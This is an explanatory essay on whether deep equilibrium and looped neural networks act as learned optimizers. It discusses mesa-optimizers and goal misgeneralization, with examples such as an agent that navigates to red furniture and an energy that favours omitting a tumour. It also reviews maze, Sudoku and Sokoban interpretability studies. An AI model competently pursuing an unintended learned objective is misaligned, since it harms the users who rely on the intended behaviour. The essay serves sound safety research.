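Comparing a network's inputs and outputs can't show whether it is an optimizing system. Researchers have to change its state during a run, let the run continue, and see where it ends. The path-independence test of Anil and colleagues comes close, because it starts the solver from the final state it reached for a different input. A good score is evidence that the state has a wide basin of attraction, but the test doesn't change the weights or the solver's memory, so it measures robustness along only some of the system's dimensions.

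## Does such a network search for outputs that serve an objective of its own?

An optimizing system in Flint's sense only has to end up in its target set. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower term, optimizer, which depends on what happens inside the system. An optimizer searches a space, such as a set of possible outputs or plans, for members that score well on an objective it represents explicitly.

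Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective. A chess program that examines thousands of moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. Gradient descent is one because it searches for weights with a low training loss, but Hubinger and colleagues say that the image classifiers it produces generally aren't. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and said that optimization is notoriously difficult to define.

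### Mesa-objectives

Training may sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their outputs, so the resulting network can have any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs on the training tasks.

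For example, suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things would score perfectly. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, it would skilfully navigate to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this more than about ordinary errors because the agent keeps its abilities in the new building but uses them to pursue an unintended objective. They also worry that a system might contain a powerful search that its programmers didn't intend.

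They expected training to favour search when tasks vary a lot. In their toy model, training has a budget P of "optimization power", and producing a network that does x units of its own optimization on each task uses up f(x) of it. Training spreads the rest over N different tasks, so each task receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, which is 5 for 10 tasks and 20 for 40.

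Two of the paper's other hypotheses are relevant to looped models and DEQs. Recurrence may favour mesa-optimizers because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to search. Weight sharing may also favour them because it pushes training towards compact solutions, and a general search procedure can be more compact than a long list of special rules. The paper argued for both on theoretical grounds and reported no experiments on them.

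### The solver's criterion

A DEQ's solver nearly meets the definition. It searches the set of all states, each of which the last layer could turn into an answer, and its program contains an explicit measure of success, the fixed-point residual.

How much the residual, f(z; x) − z, guides the search depends on the solver. Plain iteration uses it only as a stopping test, and moves to f(z; x) whether the residual is growing or shrinking. Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration also use it to compute each step.

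However, designers chose this criterion, so it isn't a mesa-objective. Training does determine which states score well, because the residual depends on the learned map f. But the residual doesn't rank one answer above another, and it was close to zero even in the Sudoku networks that settled on wrong grids. It also doesn't refer to anything outside the computer.

### Selection and control

A solver usually follows one path, so it may not compare options at all. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, gets direct feedback on how good that option is, and is judged only on its final choice. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly modifies a candidate solution and scores the result, is an example. A control process gets one path through the world, and each decision affects which options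 remain. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't return to its launch point and try a different route.

By these criteria, a DEQ's solver is closer to selection. It can compute the residual of any state at any time, a bad intermediate state does no lasting harm, and only the final state affects the output. The solver can still count as selection even though it follows a single path. Demski counts local search as selection, although it considers only small changes to its current option, and Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search.

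Plain iteration is a weaker case of search because it never uses a score to choose its next state. Each pass applies a correction without comparing alternatives, more like a thermostat, which Demski lists as a controller. Huang, Geng and Kolter ran a network from 128 starting states and kept the result with the smallest residual. That is clearly selection, but people wrote both the procedure and its criterion.

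In a comment on Demski's essay, a member of the team behind the 2019 definition explained why it covers only selection. The commenter argued that a selector given a very different input will still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had little confidence in this argument and added that the damage ultimately comes from behaviour. Demski replied that a controller could have a model of the world and a represented goal without searching. A network that isn't an optimizer in the 2019 sense could therefore still pursue something its designers didn't intend.

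### An energy implied by the weights

Even if the solver's criterion isn't a learned objective, training might have produced one elsewhere, such as an energy function E that the update map descends.

Some networks are designed to optimize a learned objective. *i-DEQ* (2026) describes an image-restoration model whose forward pass minimizes a learned energy, and *What's in a Prior?* (2023) introduces networks that are exactly the proximal operator of a learned function. If descending an energy counts as search, i-DEQ meets all three parts of the definition. Its designers intended the optimization, but the learned energy could still be wrong. If the training images contained few tumours, the energy might be lower for a restored scan that omits a patient's tumour than for one that shows it. A researcher could check by comparing the two energies.

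If a DEQ is not built with an energy function, its convergence is not evidence that it has one, as *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) also points out. To show that it does, researchers would have to apply the symmetry test and then reconstruct the energy E.

Even finding an energy E for a network might not show that the network represents E. The map 0.5z + x has an energy, but it consists of only one multiplication and one addition. To show that a network uses its energy as an objective, researchers would need to find a quantity inside it that tracks E and show that changing this quantity changes where the state moves. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that such judgements are hard because "optimizer" lacks a precise definition.

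### Learned coefficients in an optimization layer

An optimization layer such as OptNet or SATNet fits the definition most easily. Its solver searches for a state that scores well on an explicit objective, and training can set that objective's coefficients. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimization. They suggest that it may make training less likely to produce a separate search process, and may let designers train the objective directly.

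A layer that solves an optimization problem may not have learned the intended one. For example, the layer that minimizes ½z² − xz subject to z ≤ h might have an intended limit of 3 but be trained only on inputs below 2. Any h of 2 or more then fits the training data perfectly. If training leaves h at 2.2, an input of 5 gives 2.2. This correctly solves the learned problem, but the intended output is 3.

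The evidence is unusually easy to get here, because a researcher can read h from the weights. In a large network, the difficulty is working out what the variables stand for. If earlier layers produce the layer's inputs, a researcher learns little from a coefficient that penalizes z₁₇ without knowing what z₁₇ encodes.

### An objective inside the update map

The update map could also contain a search that nobody programmed. Showing this would require evidence that the network represents several candidate outputs, that some internal quantity ranks them, and that changing this quantity changes which one the network selects.

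The objective also has to be more than a description that would fit any network. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, write each pass of a looped model as a gradient step on −⟨o, t⟩, the negative inner product of the block's input o and its output t. They treat t as a constant, so the gradient with respect to o is −t. With a step size of 1 and enough weight decay to erase the old state, the new state is t, which the block would have produced anyway. The same derivation works for the map z + 1, which has no fixed point. The derivation helped the researchers design more accurate loops, but it isn't evidence that a loop has learned an objective. *Defining optimization* notes a similar problem for systems in general, that one can always claim whatever happened was the target.

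Regression gives a more informative example. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. A network could find the slope w by gradient descent on the average of ½(wx − y)² over the two pairs. The gradient is 2.5w − 5, and a step size of 0.2 gives

w ← 0.5w + 1

Starting from 0, the predictions for the input 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and they approach 6. This is the scalar map 0.5z + x with x = 1, but here the network would compute 0.5 and 1 from the examples in order to reduce an error.

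Gatmiry and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a procedure can be the best one for a loop to learn. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the looped block with the lowest expected loss on linear regression prompts performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent per pass. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which here compensates for how widely the inputs vary in each direction.

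The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) proposes two ways to test whether trained models do this. One is to compare the model's predictions after each pass with the algorithm's after each step, and the other is to vary the spread of the inputs. In the example, doubling the inputs and outputs to (2, 4) and (4, 8) turns the update into −w + 4, which alternates between 0 and 4. A network that had learned this procedure with this step size should fail in the same way, even though the correct slope is still 2.

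*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports related evidence from ordinary transformers trained to predict sequences. Linear readouts recovered the next value more accurately from deeper layers and with longer contexts. This is consistent with gradual optimization, but we would expect the same from any network that improves its prediction layer by layer. If these networks do minimize prediction error on their context, that objective is close to the one their designers trained them on.

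### Mazes and Sudoku

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examined two networks that had learned to find the shortest path through a maze: a looped model called DT-Net and a DEQ called PI-Net. Both had trained only on mazes with a single route from start to finish. The researchers added loops to the mazes, so that several routes were possible. A network that minimized path length would output the shortest route.

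DT-Net instead left entire loops in its answers. Dead-end filling, an algorithm that closes off dead ends until none remain, fails in the same way. It leaves only the solution when a maze has one route, but leaves both routes open when there are two. DT-Net gave the same output as this algorithm, whether or not that output was correct, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. PI-Net's answers often looked similar but had pieces missing.

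Dead-end filling converges to a fixed point without measuring or comparing paths, so DT-Net's match with it is evidence against the idea that DT-Net searches for short paths. The match is incomplete, because DT-Net and PI-Net also failed on mazes that dead-end filling would solve. When the start had more than one open neighbour, accuracy on the smallest mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net.

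Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues an unintended goal, may explain the failures on mazes with loops. Their results show that the networks learned a rule that stops working when the mazes change, but the researchers didn't locate a goal inside either network.

The number of repeated digits in a Sudoku grid is a plausible internal objective for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, since the model could compute it without the answer key. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found a wrong fixed point at a shallow minimum of this count, but also concluded that the model "does not really strategize its search". *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that the earlier study didn't test whether the features it identified affect the model's inference. A better test would be to find where the model computes the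 count, if it does, and alter the count there.

### A network that plans

The clearest case of learned search is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The network applies the same three layers three times before each move. Its designers trained it by rewarding success and gave it no planning algorithm. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network's internal plans improve with more computation, and that it often paces around before acting, which gives it time to refine its plans.

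*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network plans. Part of the network's state is a set of grids that match the game board. High activation at one square of a "push right" grid, for example, means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Erasing the memory of the 59 grids that hold plans lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of those grids lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers could make the network take a different move of their choice 88% of the time by editing the grids for box and player movement.

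Plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and erases it. If two routes remain, the more active one suppresses the other. Removing the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active, so the choice does depend on them. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks, trained separately.

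The activations also work somewhat like scores, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But unlike the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, they don't measure a path's length. The network usually takes short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "model organism of mesa-optimization". The evidence that it searches among candidate plans is strong, because it comes from changing the mechanism as well as observing it. There is weaker evidence for an explicitly represented objective, because the scores are spread over many squares and the preference for short paths comes from the speed at which plans grow. Still, these findings are much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues described than anything found in the maze or Sudoku studies.

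The Sokoban network makes three passes per move whether or not its state has settled, so it isn't a DEQ, and learned search doesn't require a fixed point. Nobody seems to have found a comparable search inside a DEQ. Research on looped language models has mostly addressed other questions. Blayney and colleagues studied whether the state settles and what each layer does. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which covers eight models, says that what happens to their internal states remains largely unexplored.

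Convergence alone does not make a DEQ a mesa-optimizer. Its solver may count as an optimizer if "search" is defined broadly, but people wrote the solver's objective. Whether a particular DEQ has also learned an objective depends on its update map and cannot be determined from the form of the fixed-point equation.

### Solving a subproblem

Knowing that a solver's objective is harmless may tell us little about the system that uses it. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that iterative solvers often handle only a subproblem. For example, a program that solves z² − 2z − 1 = 0 with the quadratic formula needs the square root of 8, which it may find by iteration. The iteration's objective is to find a number whose square is 8, which doesn't involve the original equation. If a mistake elsewhere in the program passes it 12 instead, the iteration will converge just as well, but the program will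 return the wrong roots.

The commenter's other example was finding a matrix's eigenvectors. Standard algorithms look for one direction at a time, in smaller and smaller subspaces, and the part that organizes these searches isn't itself an iterative optimizer. Training can produce a solver for one of these searches. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent trains a looped transformer to repeatedly multiply a vector by a matrix and rescale it, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The solver doesn't determine how a larger system uses that direction, so the commenter warned that aligning such solvers may not be the same as aligning the whole AI.

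A system can have an objective even if the DEQ inside it has none. Suppose a DEQ predicts that action x will have the outcome 2x, and a program tries the actions 1, 2 and 3 and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to 4. The program chooses action 2, but if someone changes the target to 6, it chooses action 3. The DEQ's weights are the same in both cases, and its solver converges equally well for all three actions.
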